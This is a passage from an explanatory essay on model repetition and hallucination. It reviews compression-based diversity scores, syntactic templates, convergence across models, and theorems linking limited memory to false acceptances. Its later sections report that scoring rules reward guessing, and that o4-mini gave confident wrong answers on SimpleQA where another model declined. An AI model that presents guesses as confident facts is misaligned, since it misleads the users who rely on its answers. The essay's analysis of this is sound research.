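Researchers also use compression to measure how repetitive a model's answers are. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends joining all the answers into one file, compressing it with gzip, and dividing the original size by the compressed size. A higher number means more repetition. The researchers tested this measure on six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, using their summaries of 500 news articles. Summaries written by people scored 2.28, GPT-4's scored 2.36, and StableLM's, the most repetitive, scored 2.72.

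Length distorts these scores, because longer texts tend to contain more repetition. StableLM's summaries averaged 133 words and the human ones 52. The original articles, written by journalists and averaging 452 words, scored 2.62, higher than five of the six models. When the researchers cut all the summaries to the same length, the models' summaries were still more repetitive than the human ones.

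*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) found the opposite with a similar measure. Gzip reduced human text to 54% of its size but machine text only to 59%. GPT-2, however, predicted the machine text better, at roughly 4.9 bits per token compared with 5.3 for the human text. Gzip and GPT-2 can disagree because gzip finds only strings that recur within the file, while a language model can also predict a stock phrase that occurs once. The study measured each sample separately, so a phrase that recurred from one answer to the next wouldn't have lowered its gzip ratios. Gzip scores therefore help identify stock phrases only when the file contains many answers.

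### Repeated sentence patterns

Two answers can share a pattern without using all the same words. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that recur across a collection of texts. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" follow the same template: article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

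In a study of eight models, the models' writing contained more templates (repeated sequences of parts of speech) than human writing on the same tasks. The study focused most on OLMo-7B, because its developers published its training data. When OLMo-7B summarised film reviews, about 97% of its summaries contained at least one common six-word template. The phrase "a poignant, beautifully shot film", from one summary, didn't appear in the pretraining data, but 33 of the 35 templates in the summaries did.

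Of the templates in model-written text, 76% also appeared in pretraining data, compared with 35% for human-written text. OLMo already predicted templates better than other six-word sequences in its first saved copy, after 4 billion tokens of training. This fits the earlier finding that networks learn common patterns before rare facts.

### Similar answers from different models

Different models can also give the same answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations. It compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. Identical texts have a similarity of 1.

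For a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same prompt was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

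The models' answers do converge, but less than these similarity scores suggest, because any two answers to one prompt share a topic and usually a format. Answers to unrelated prompts, which score only about 0.11, are therefore a poor comparison. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead measured pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of same-prompt pairs in one of the tests by Jiang and colleagues.

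Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models, 50 times each, to "Write a metaphor about time". A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so this is an extreme example. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has measured how often they would do so in reply to this prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial with paid participants, but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

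### Training text, sampling and human ratings

The compression analogy explains the repetition that a model picks up from its training text. But a perfect predictor would use a rare metaphor as often as the training text does. Two later steps can make common answers more common than they were in that text.

One cause is decoding, the step that picks tokens from the model's probabilities. The temperature setting, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the 90/10 coin, a temperature of 0.5 increases the probability of heads from 90% to 98.8%. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the most probable tokens, the fewest whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, the coin always lands heads, because heads alone reaches 0.9. Jiang and colleagues used this value in their main test, so any token with a probability of at least 0.9 was certain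 to be picked.

In an extreme example, Shaib and colleagues had OLMo write many texts from an empty prompt, then compressed the texts' part-of-speech sequences. The compression ratio was 5.8 with ordinary random sampling and 703 when OLMo always chose the most probable token, presumably because it then wrote the same text every time.

Less extreme settings made little difference to the film summaries. Between 96% and 98% of them contained a template at every setting tried, but the researchers varied temperature and top-p only between 0.8 and 0.95. The 61% figure in the test by Jiang and colleagues also comes from a sampling method meant to make answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the method doesn't increase variety, which makes it a weak test of whether decoding causes the repetition.

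The other step is preference training, in which developers adjust a pretrained model to produce answers that people rate highly. They usually also penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard formulation, the best possible result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two openings for an email were equally likely, one scores 1 point higher, and β is 0.25. The preferred opening becomes about 55 times as likely as the other, so the model uses it 98% of the time. The entropy of the choice falls from 1 bit to 0.13 bits, even if people only slightly prefer one opening and both are perfectly good.

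Shaib and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, which found that preference training reduced diversity, mainly in word choice. Shaib and colleagues' own results show that templates survive preference training. Since the templates already appear early in pretraining, preference training can't be their original source, but it may still contribute to the similarity between models. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) found that three models all overused phrases such as "hung in the air", and suggests that their developers had used overlapping examples of good answers or had trained one model on another's output. Jiang and colleagues also mention shared data and model-written training text as possible causes, but leave the question open.

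Decoding and preference training have no counterpart in a file compressor, which restores what went in. Both can make an answer rare without removing it from the weights. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their prompts, for example by telling the model it was a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. If the weights had lost the other metaphors, a different prompt could not have brought them back. The gain was limited, though, because the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the share of answers that fitted no clear category roughly doubled.

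## Why would limited storage produce confident falsehoods?

A different prompt can bring back a rare metaphor but not a birthday that the weights don't hold. Chiang's comparison explains how the birthday gets lost, but not why the model then gives a wrong date instead of leaving a blank, as a compressed file easily could. Other informal versions of the comparison have the same gap. For example, *Do You Remember?* (Yu, Zheng and Yu, 2026) calls hallucination an inherent property of lossy decompression, but a lossy decompressor could also return "date missing".

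Guo and Li (2026) prove in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that, under certain conditions, a model with limited memory does best if it recognises every true claim and also accepts some false ones.

### Recognising a set of facts

Guo and Li consider random facts such as birthdays, which a model can't infer from any pattern. Their setup includes a claim of the form "Nadia's birthday is 4 March" for every person and date. A few of these claims are true. The model receives one claim at a time and returns a confidence score between 0 and 1.

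They also assume a closed world, in which the training data contained every true claim and all other claims are false. This rules out the most familiar cause of error, a fact that the model never encountered. With unlimited memory, a model could store every true claim and reject everything else, so any remaining errors must come from limited memory.

Programmers face the same task when a program has to check whether an item is on a list that is too long to store. Burton Bloom published a solution in 1970, now called a Bloom filter. It consists of a row of bits that all start at 0 and a few hash functions, which are fixed recipes for turning any item into a position in the row. Adding an item sets the bits at its positions to 1. To check an item, the program looks at the bits at that item's positions. If any of them is 0, the item is certainly not on the list. If they are all 1, the program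 reports that the item is on the list.

Suppose the filter uses two hash functions. Adding "Nadia, 4 March" sets bits 2 and 7, and adding "Tom, 9 June" sets bits 5 and 8. If "Nadia, 11 May" hashes to positions 2 and 5, the filter accepts it although nobody added it, and returns the same "yes" it would for an entry that was added.

For a filter with m bits, n items and k hash functions, *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) gives the usual approximation for the share of wrong items that pass:

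(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With 10 bits per item and seven hash functions, a Bloom filter wrongly accepts about 0.8% of items that are not on the list. It never rejects an item that is on the list, so all its errors are false acceptances. One use Bloom had in mind was a hyphenation program, in which most words followed simple rules and the rest needed a slow search on disk. A false acceptance there caused only an unnecessary search, but when a chatbot makes the same kind of error, the user gets a false statement.

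### Why false acceptances save memory

An idealised filter shows how accepting some false claims can save storage. Suppose a computer can generate an endless series of numbered tables, each of which marks every possible claim "accept" with probability 1/4 and "reject" otherwise. To store n facts, the computer searches for a table that accepts all of them. Each table does so with probability (1/4)^n, so the search takes about 4^n tables, and storing the number of the right one takes about 2n bits. The filter then recognises every fact using about 2 bits per fact. It also accepts about a quarter of all false claims, because the search checked only the facts. Guo and Li construct a filter that works on a similar principle, with equations instead of tables, and note that it is too slow for practical use.

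Exact storage takes far more memory. In one of their experiments, the facts are 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. There are 26^15 possible strings, so an exact list would take about 58 bits per string. A memory with 2 bits per string could hold only about one string in 29 exactly. With longer strings it would hold an even smaller share, while the table method would still recognise all of them at 2 bits each.

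The general theorem covers scores as well as yes-or-no answers. Let P be the distribution of the model's scores on true claims and Q the distribution of its scores on false claims. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P ‖ Q) is the average of log₂(P / Q) over the scores of true claims. Earlier it measured the extra bits needed when predicting with the wrong probabilities. Here it gives the probability that n scores drawn from Q would look like scores drawn from P, which is roughly 2^(−n × KL). In the table example, facts always pass and false claims pass a quarter of the time, so the divergence is log₂(1 ÷ 1/4), or 2 bits.

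Suppose the average error on true claims and the average error on false claims are each capped. Guo and Li prove that the smallest possible memory per fact is then the smallest KL(P ‖ Q) among all pairs of distributions P and Q that meet both caps. The theorem holds in the limit where the number of facts grows and facts become a vanishing share of all possible claims.

### The best use of b bits

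Guo and Li then apply the theorem to log-loss, which penalises a score of x by −ln x if the claim is true and by −ln(1 − x) if it is false. A high score for a false claim is very costly, so one might expect a model that is short of memory to give doubtful claims middling scores. The best arrangement with b bits per fact is different:

- Every fact gets the same score x.
- A fraction 2^(−b) of false claims also gets exactly x.
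- All other false claims get 0.

The memory sorts claims into those that pass and those that fail. Every fact passes, so a claim that fails is certainly false and can safely get a score of 0. The memory has no information to separate true from false among the claims that pass, so they all get the same score.

Each birthday has 364 wrong dates. The number of them that share the true date's score would be, on average:

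- with 2 bits per birthday, 364 × 2^(−2) = 91
- with 10 bits per birthday, 364 × 2^(−10) ≈ 0.36

These figures are only an illustration, because the theorem describes the limit where true claims are extremely rare, whereas here one date in 365 is true. Guo and Li also derive a first correction for less extreme cases. At 2 bits, it changes the required memory by less than a hundredth of a bit, so the figure of 91 is sound. At 10 bits, the correction is about 2 bits, which is too large for the approximation to be reliable. Storing one of 365 dates takes only about 8.5 bits (log₂ 365), so 10 bits should leave no wrong dates.

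The memory determines how many false claims pass, but not how high x is. That depends on how heavily true and false claims count in training. If they count equally, the best value is

x = 1 / (1 + 2^(−b))

which is 0.8 with 2 bits and 0.999 with 10. But if the model has to judge all 365 dates equally often, the best score for the true date and the 91 wrong ones is 1/92, or about 1%. So the theorem explains why a false date can be indistinguishable from the true one. It yields confident falsehoods only if true claims also carry a lot of weight in training.

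### Why a threshold doesn't help

In the best arrangement, having the model answer only when its score exceeds some threshold can't separate the facts from the false claims that share their score, x. A threshold below x lets through all the facts and those false claims, and a threshold above x blocks everything.

A model could use its memory differently from the start and give up some facts in order to accept fewer false claims. Suppose it recognises a share α of facts and accepts a share β of false claims. The memory this takes per fact is at least

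α log₂(α / β) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α) / (1 − β))

With 2 bits, recognising every fact means accepting 25% of false claims. Recognising half the facts lowers this to 1.6%, or about 6 wrong dates per birthday instead of 91. Accepting no false claims while recognising any share of the facts would take infinite memory in the limit. Guo and Li conclude that there can be no "reverse Bloom filter", which would forget some items but never accept a wrong one. The same trade-off applies to any procedure that ends in a yes or no, including several rounds of checking, unless it uses outside information.

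The infinite cost comes from an endless supply of false claims, however, and a birthday has only 364 wrong alternatives. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, analyse questions of this kind, which have K possible answers and one right one. Exact storage takes log₂ K bits per fact. If a model has to answer every question and may get a share D of them wrong, it needs at least

log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1)

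bits per fact, where h(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. This is a rate-distortion function, which gives the fewest bits that keep the errors below a given level. The best use of 2 bits per birthday depends heavily on the task:

| Task | Best result with 2 bits per birthday |
|---|---|
| Judge each date true or false, accepting every true one | Accepts the true date and about 91 wrong ones |
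| Name one date for every person | Right for about 34% of people, wrong for the rest |
| Name a date or leave a blank, with no wrong dates | Right for about 23% of people, blank for the rest |

The last row assumes, as Wang and colleagues do, that keeping track of which facts are in memory costs nothing.

So limited storage doesn't by itself force a model to state false birthdays. The model could store just under a quarter of them exactly and leave the rest blank. Guo and Li's explanation works better for claims with a huge number of plausible alternatives, such as book references and legal cases, because storing those exactly takes so much space. For birthdays, something else, such as scoring that rewards guessing, has to make a blank worse than a wrong date.

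### Tests on strings and book numbers

Guo and Li trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to tell the 15,145 random strings from other strings of the same length. The networks had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters. Each training step used all the true strings and an equal number of new false ones, labeled true or false. After training, most false strings scored near 0, but some scored as high as the true strings, as the theorem predicts.

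Guo and Li measured how close the networks came to the ideal by comparing the actual divergence between the score distributions for true and false strings with the smallest divergence that would give the same average losses. The actual divergence was about 12% above the minimum when true and false strings counted equally, and 20% above it when true strings counted four times as much. In one run with equal weights, the minimum was 1.61 bits per string. At that level, the ideal arrangement gives about a third of all false strings the same score as the true ones.

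The match was not exact. When true strings counted for little in training, the scores of both groups spread out instead of gathering at two points. The gap also widened to 40% or more when true strings made up 30% of all possible strings, which is far from the limit that the theorem describes. (An appendix puts the share of true strings in the main experiment at about 0.3%. For random strings of 15 letters, it would be around 10^−17.)

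A second experiment used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with 2 billion parameters. Guo and Li trained adapters, small sets of extra weights, to recognise either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. In twelve runs, the divergence was between 14% and 22% above the minimum. Results were no better for ISBNs than for random numbers, which Guo and Li take as evidence that the model's earlier training didn't change the trade-off. But the false ISBNs had real opening digits and valid check digits, so knowing the format could hardly have helped.

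These experiments support the predicted shape of the errors fairly well, but they involve models that judge labelled claims, while a chatbot mostly produces its own. For evidence about generated text, Guo and Li cite Pan and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies. On people who appeared only four times in training, a network with about 253 million parameters was right about 40% of the time, and one with 7.2 million was wrong about almost everyone. The networks wrote grammatical biographies with false details. The training biographies presumably had no blanks, so the networks had no examples of leaving a detail blank.

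### Rules, facts and traces of the sample

Most knowledge is not a list of unrelated strings. If Bob is Alice's father and Carol is Bob's mother, then Carol is Alice's grandmother, and a model that knows the rule doesn't need to store that conclusion. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, extend the theory to a world with both rules and facts. (Anxin Guo is an author of both papers.) They divide the information that a model's weights hold about its training data into three parts:

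total = rules + facts that the rules don't supply + traces of the sample

In the example, the rule is that a father's mother is a grandmother, and the facts to store are the two about Bob. The traces record which true statements happened to be in the training data, for example whether the sentence about Alice and Carol was included. They add no information about the family beyond the rule and the two facts.

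All three parts draw on the same budget. If the model recognises all n stored facts and accepts a share β of false claims about them, then in the limit where true claims are rare

rules + traces + n × log₂(1/β) ≤ budget

This version is in bits, whereas Xu and colleagues use natural logarithms. Suppose a model can store 5,000 bits and has 1,000 facts to learn. If the rules take 2,000 bits and the traces take 1,000, each fact gets 2 bits, and the model must accept at least 25% of false claims. Without the traces, each fact would get 3 bits, and the minimum would fall to 12.5%.

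A model can therefore learn rules well and still get facts wrong. It might apply the grandmother rule perfectly but have the wrong father for Alice, and so give her the wrong grandmother too. A small generalisation gap is compatible with few traces, but it doesn't show that the model can tell a true claim about Alice's father from a false one. Xu and colleagues describe hallucination as "unwanted generalization", in which confidence spreads from known facts to false claims.

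Rules also save memory, because one stored fact can support many conclusions. Wang and colleagues showed this by training adapters on questions whose answers depended on a smaller number of underlying facts. The adapters could handle more of these questions before errors rose than when every question had its own random answer. Whether learning a rule leaves more or less room for facts depends on how much memory the rule takes up and how many facts it replaces.

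Xu and colleagues tested the competition on invented family-like networks of people and relations. Each fact had three tokens, such as a person, a relation and another person. They trained transformers with 0.66 million to 18.4 million parameters on 24,704 stored facts plus varying numbers of facts that followed from them by rules. They then set the threshold at the lowest probability a model gave to any true fact and counted the false versions of the stored facts that scored at least that high.

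Smaller models generally accepted the fewest false claims when the training data contained a balanced mix of stored and derived facts. Larger models did well with a wider range of mixes. In another test, Xu and colleagues varied the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 while keeping the numbers of training facts fixed. With more rules, models of the same size accepted more false claims, and a model needed more parameters to accept none.

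The results fit the idea of a shared budget, but the threshold makes them hard to interpret. A single true fact with a very low probability lowers the threshold for everything else. As written, the definition of true facts includes derived ones that weren't in the training data. If a model fails to learn one of the 6,400 rules, the threshold may drop and the count of false claims jump, even if the model remembers the stored facts as well as before. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments provide only qualitative evidence and don't measure the three kinds of information. Their theorem also doesn't determine how training will divide the budget.

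### How well the assumptions fit

Real facts are rarely completely random. A person's name, for example, gives clues about their nationality, and a model can use such clues without storing anything extra for each person. The theory applies to what the model can't infer from these clues. The clues may also make errors more convincing, because the false claims that remain will be consistent with them.

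**A closed world.** Many true claims are missing from any training text, so a model that rejected everything it hadn't encountered would reject some truths. Guo and Li's closed world removes this problem, which makes the task easier than it is in reality, so the errors they predict would occur even with perfect data. Their setting is also less realistic because their networks receive as many false claims as true ones, all labeled, while pretraining provides ordinary text in which false claims carry no labels. Pretraining does discourage wrong dates indirectly, because any probability the model gives to a wrong date is unavailable for the right one. But Guo and Li's theorem uses a different loss, which scores each claim separately.

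The theorem takes the memory budget b as given, and it isn't obvious why b should be small. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold nearly 2 billion birthdays of 8.5 bits each, if it stored nothing else. Guo and Li argue that much less memory is available for rare facts, because common settings such as weight decay discourage memorisation and general patterns take up memory first. Extra memory also has diminishing returns, since each additional bit per fact halves the number of false claims that pass. Going from 2 bits to 3 removes about 45 of the 91 wrong dates, but going from 7 to 8 removes only one or two.

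If this is right, more training on a particular set of facts should increase their share of the storage budget and reduce errors about them. Guo and Li also recommend putting more weight on rejecting false claims during training. In their experiments, putting extra weight on true claims helped models recognize facts but also made them accept far more false claims.

Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a model can run out of room to store facts. They trained adapters for the language model Qwen3-8B on random names, each paired with one of ten labels. With few pairs, the model recalled nearly all of them. As the number of pairs grew, its error rate rose towards 90%, the rate for random guessing, though the rise came later with larger adapters. With the same kind of training, a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, failed earlier on reworded questions than on direct ones.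 Both models had trained on all the facts in these tests, so missing data can't explain the errors. The experiment shows that limited memory causes wrong answers, but it doesn't show why a model gives them instead of declining to answer, because the task offered only the ten labels and no way to abstain.

### Retrieval as extra memory

Many chatbots can search a collection of documents and add relevant passages to the prompt before answering, which developers call retrieval. If the prompt contains the sentence "Nadia's birthday is 4 March", the weights don't have to supply the 8.5 bits that specify the date. They only have to store what the model needs to read and use the sentence. The limit on b applies to what the weights store, and the document collection can grow without changing them.

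A search also avoids the problem with thresholds, because checking a doubtful date against a birth certificate adds new information, which checking it against the same weights does not. Guo and Li, Xu and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all suggest retrieval as a way around the memory limit.

The system then depends on finding the right document and using it correctly. Wang and colleagues gave models long prompts containing many facts, then asked about facts near the middle using different wording. The models made more errors as the number of facts increased, even though the prompt always contained the answer. Wang and colleagues compare this to the shortage of memory in the weights, but only as an analogy, because nobody has measured how many bits of a long prompt a model can use at once.

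## Which false answers does lost detail not explain?

Guo and Li's theorem and Chiang's comparison both concern facts that were in the training text but were lost from the weights. A model can also be wrong about a fact that was not in its training text, or repeat a falsehood that its weights retained. Even when detail is missing, whether the model makes something up depends partly on how developers score its answers.

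### Facts the model never encountered

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters. In May 2025, researchers asked it for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The most likely reason for the wrong answers is that few or no pages in the training text mention the date.

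Kalai and colleagues start by comparing two tasks, writing true statements and recognising them. Any language model can serve as a judge of statements. To test one, compute the probability that the model gives it, and accept the statement if that probability exceeds a threshold. A model that reliably wrote true statements would make a good judge, so where good judging is impossible, reliable writing should be too. The exact relationship is

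error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and the threshold is 1/E. Half the statements in the judging test come from the source of the training text, which Kalai and colleagues assume has no errors. The other half are false statements picked at random. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often the source contains them. A small δ means the model is well calibrated in this respect.

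Suppose the source gives the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, but the training sample covers only 800 of them. The model learns those 800 perfectly. When it writes about any of the other 200, it picks one of the 365 dates with equal probability. There are 364,000 false statements and 2,000 valid ones, because "I don't know Nadia's birthday" also counts as valid. Each date for an unknown person has a probability of 1/1,000 × 1/365, just below the threshold, so the judge rejects them all, including the 200 true ones. It is therefore wrong on 20% of the true half of the test, or 10% overall. δ is zero, because 80% of both the model's output and the source lies above the threshold. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 19.5%, and the model's actual rate is 19.9%.

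The inequality holds because both kinds of mistake by the judge correspond to false output. The judge accepts a false statement only if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, so the share of false statements it accepts can't exceed the probability that the model writes one of those statements. If the judge rejects 20% of the source text, a calibrated model must also write low-probability statements about 20% of the time. The valid ones have a total probability of at most V/E, so the rest of that 20% is false.

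A model that wrote "I don't know" about the 200 people would make no errors. All its output would lie above the threshold, while only 80% of the source does, so δ would be 20% and the formula would guarantee nothing. But pretraining discourages this. The source contains dates, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 of them can encode the right one in 8.5 bits. A model certain to write "I don't know" would give the right date a probability of zero, and no code of finite length could then encode it, so the best compressor of this text has to guess the dates.

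### What facts seen once reveal

Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate the share of facts missing from a training text, since nobody can count them. If we take one birthday sentence at random out of the training text and treat it as new, the chance that no other sentence covers the same person is the share of birthday sentences about people who appear only once. If that share is 20%, about 20% of new birthday questions from the same source will concern someone who isn't in the training text.

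With s for this share and N for the number of training examples, they prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For s = 0.2, a hundred million examples and perfect calibration, the minimum is 18.0%. They also prove that a calibrated learner can keep its error rate to at most 20.1% in this case. The paper's summary, that base models should get at least 20% of such birthdays wrong, rounds this up slightly. (A base model is one that has only been through pretraining.)

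The bound would apply even to a learner with unlimited memory. Such a learner could store every fact it encountered once, and its errors would fall on people it had never encountered. The result is therefore not a claim that models fail on the facts they encountered once. Errors about facts that a model encountered but failed to keep are additional to those in the theorem.

The theorem assumes that nothing else in the text gives a clue to the answer, and that people ask about each fact as often as the source mentions it. Users who mostly ask about obscure people would get more wrong answers. The theorem also covers only calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that later training made it less so.

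Some errors have nothing to do with facts. Models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model would complete "She lost it and was completely out of" using only "out of", which doesn't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the "she" and "he" versions of the sentence are equally common, the model must be wrong half the time. DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times for the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3, though the word has one. R1, a DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and counts reliably. Kalai and colleagues also list two other sources of error: problems too hard for any computer to solve in reasonable time, and prompts that differ from the training data.

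### Scoring that rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess can't score lower than "I don't know" and will sometimes score higher. For example, a model that guesses a person's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected score is about 0.003, compared with 0 for declining to answer.

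They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. With a confidence p that an answer is right, the expected score becomes

p − (1 − p) × penalty

A wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points if answering is to be worthwhile only above a confidence of t. This penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. The paper gives 2 points for t = 0.75, which doesn't match its formula. The table shows the expected score for answering. "I don't know" always scores 0, so a model should answer only where the expected score is positive.

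| Confidence in the answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer that contains some invented details. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model whose search finds nothing still scores better by guessing.

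OpenAI's web page *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the paper, defines hallucinations as "instances where a model confidently generates an answer that isn't true". It compares two of OpenAI's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The last column shows OpenAI's figures with a penalty of 1 point applied.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | With a penalty of 1 |
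|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |

On the usual score, o4-mini is slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. That difference is hard to explain by lost detail alone. The two models got about the same number of questions right, so they probably lacked about the same amount of knowledge, but o4-mini made up an answer far more often when it didn't know.

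The comparison doesn't show that test scores caused o4-mini's guessing, since the models differ in other ways too, and nobody had told either model about a penalty. OpenAI describes the influence as indirect, saying that developers compete on published accuracy figures and so build models that guess. That is plausible, but the paper contains no experiment that trains the same model under two scoring rules and compares the results. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, a later version by the same four authors, makes this argument its focus. Georgia Tech says it is due in the journal *Nature*.

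### False rules that compress well

So far the training text has contained only true statements. Real text contains many errors, and a lossless copy would reproduce every one. Compression might help a model filter them out. In the earlier table of sums, each misprint took 22 bits to store because no rule predicted it. But if the same kind of mistake occurs throughout a table, a short program can reproduce the mistakes. A learner that favours short descriptions should therefore resist scattered errors but have no reason to prefer a true rule to an equally short false one.

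Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on 5,000 mathematical problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, they all followed a single false rule for each type of problem. Krestnikov then calculated how much probability the trained networks gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one that the error generator could produce:

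share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P over all the wrong solutions)

Because each problem appeared once right and once wrong, a network that simply reproduced these frequencies would score exactly 50%.

| Parameters | Share against random errors | Share against one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

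The largest network favoured the correct solution over random errors, but only modestly. On a second set of problems, made with a different generator, a network of the same size favoured the correct solution 59.4% of the time. No network favoured the correct solution over the false rule, with shares from 43.5% to 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to length rather than to a preference for the false rule, because the false solutions were slightly shorter on average and shorter strings tend to get more probability. When both solutions had the same length, the shares were 46.7% to 49.3%.

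The low figures for small networks against random errors don't show a preference for falsehood either, because small networks assign some probability to answers that never appeared in training. When Krestnikov trained a network with 3.5 million parameters on a related set of problems with no errors, it gave the correct solution only 64.1% of the time.

### Why the usual score exaggerated the preference

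Researchers usually measure such preferences by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer and counting how often the correct one gets more probability. For the network with 86 million parameters, this happened in 87.4% of pairs. But suppose a problem has 12 possible wrong answers, and a network gives 50% probability to the correct answer and divides the rest evenly among the wrong ones, about 4% each. The correct answer then wins every comparison, even though the network is as likely to answer wrongly as correctly. With more possible wrong answers, each gets less probability, so the comparison becomes easier.

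The same flaw undermined two experiments that Krestnikov designed to show that compression causes the preference. One randomly assigned each problem one of several false rules. Predicting the errors would require extra information about which rule applied where, so the preference for the correct solution should grow. As the number of rules rose from one to ten, the share of pairs won by the correct solution rose from 47.0% to 90.1%, but its share of the probability fell from 47.9% to 38.7%.

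The other experiment used a single false rule for multiplication, which added a number from a fixed table to the correct product. The longer the table, the more bits the rule takes to describe. When the table grew from one number to 64, the share of the correct solution rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, counting only the wrong answer in the training text. When Krestnikov counted every answer the table could have produced, the share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. The networks had not learned the long table, so they spread their probability over its entries, which looked like a preference for truth when only one wrong answer was counted.

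Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference grows with the description length of the false rule, and now treats compression as the motivation for the work rather than a mechanism it has shown. The rule with one number in its table also fits the general finding poorly, because it is as consistent as a rule can be, yet the share of the correct solution stayed above 50% at every size. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

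A further experiment points to predictability. Networks with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters were trained on products to which one of ten numbers had been added. The correct solution's share was between 54% and 57% when the added number was random, and between 43% and 45% when it depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, a pattern the network could learn. The correct solution still got more probability than the wrong answer in the training text, so the learnable errors may just have made the networks' predictions less certain. A learnable pattern also takes fewer bits to store, so the experiment doesn't show whether predictability or compression explains the difference.

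Frequency made a much larger difference. Networks preferred the false rule in 72% of pairs when it supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of pairs when it supplied 80%. These comparisons don't have the flaw described above, because each problem had only one wrong answer. Krestnikov also consistently replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, for example France with Japan and Paris with Tokyo, and the networks did not favour the original text.

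This single-author preprint covers small models and mostly artificial text, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems. Its best-supported result is that the networks had no general tendency to filter out consistent falsehoods. A popular misconception is consistent and frequent, so a model may well learn it just as it would a fact. TruthfulQA, a 2022 benchmark that Krestnikov cites, found that models repeat common human falsehoods.

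### Is hallucination inevitable?

The broadest claim about false answers is that no language model can avoid them. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli published a theorem to this effect in 2024, and Suzuki, He and colleagues proved a slightly stronger version in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025). They showed that there is a way to choose which answers count as acceptable for each prompt such that every language model, whatever its design or training data, gives unacceptable answers to infinitely many prompts.

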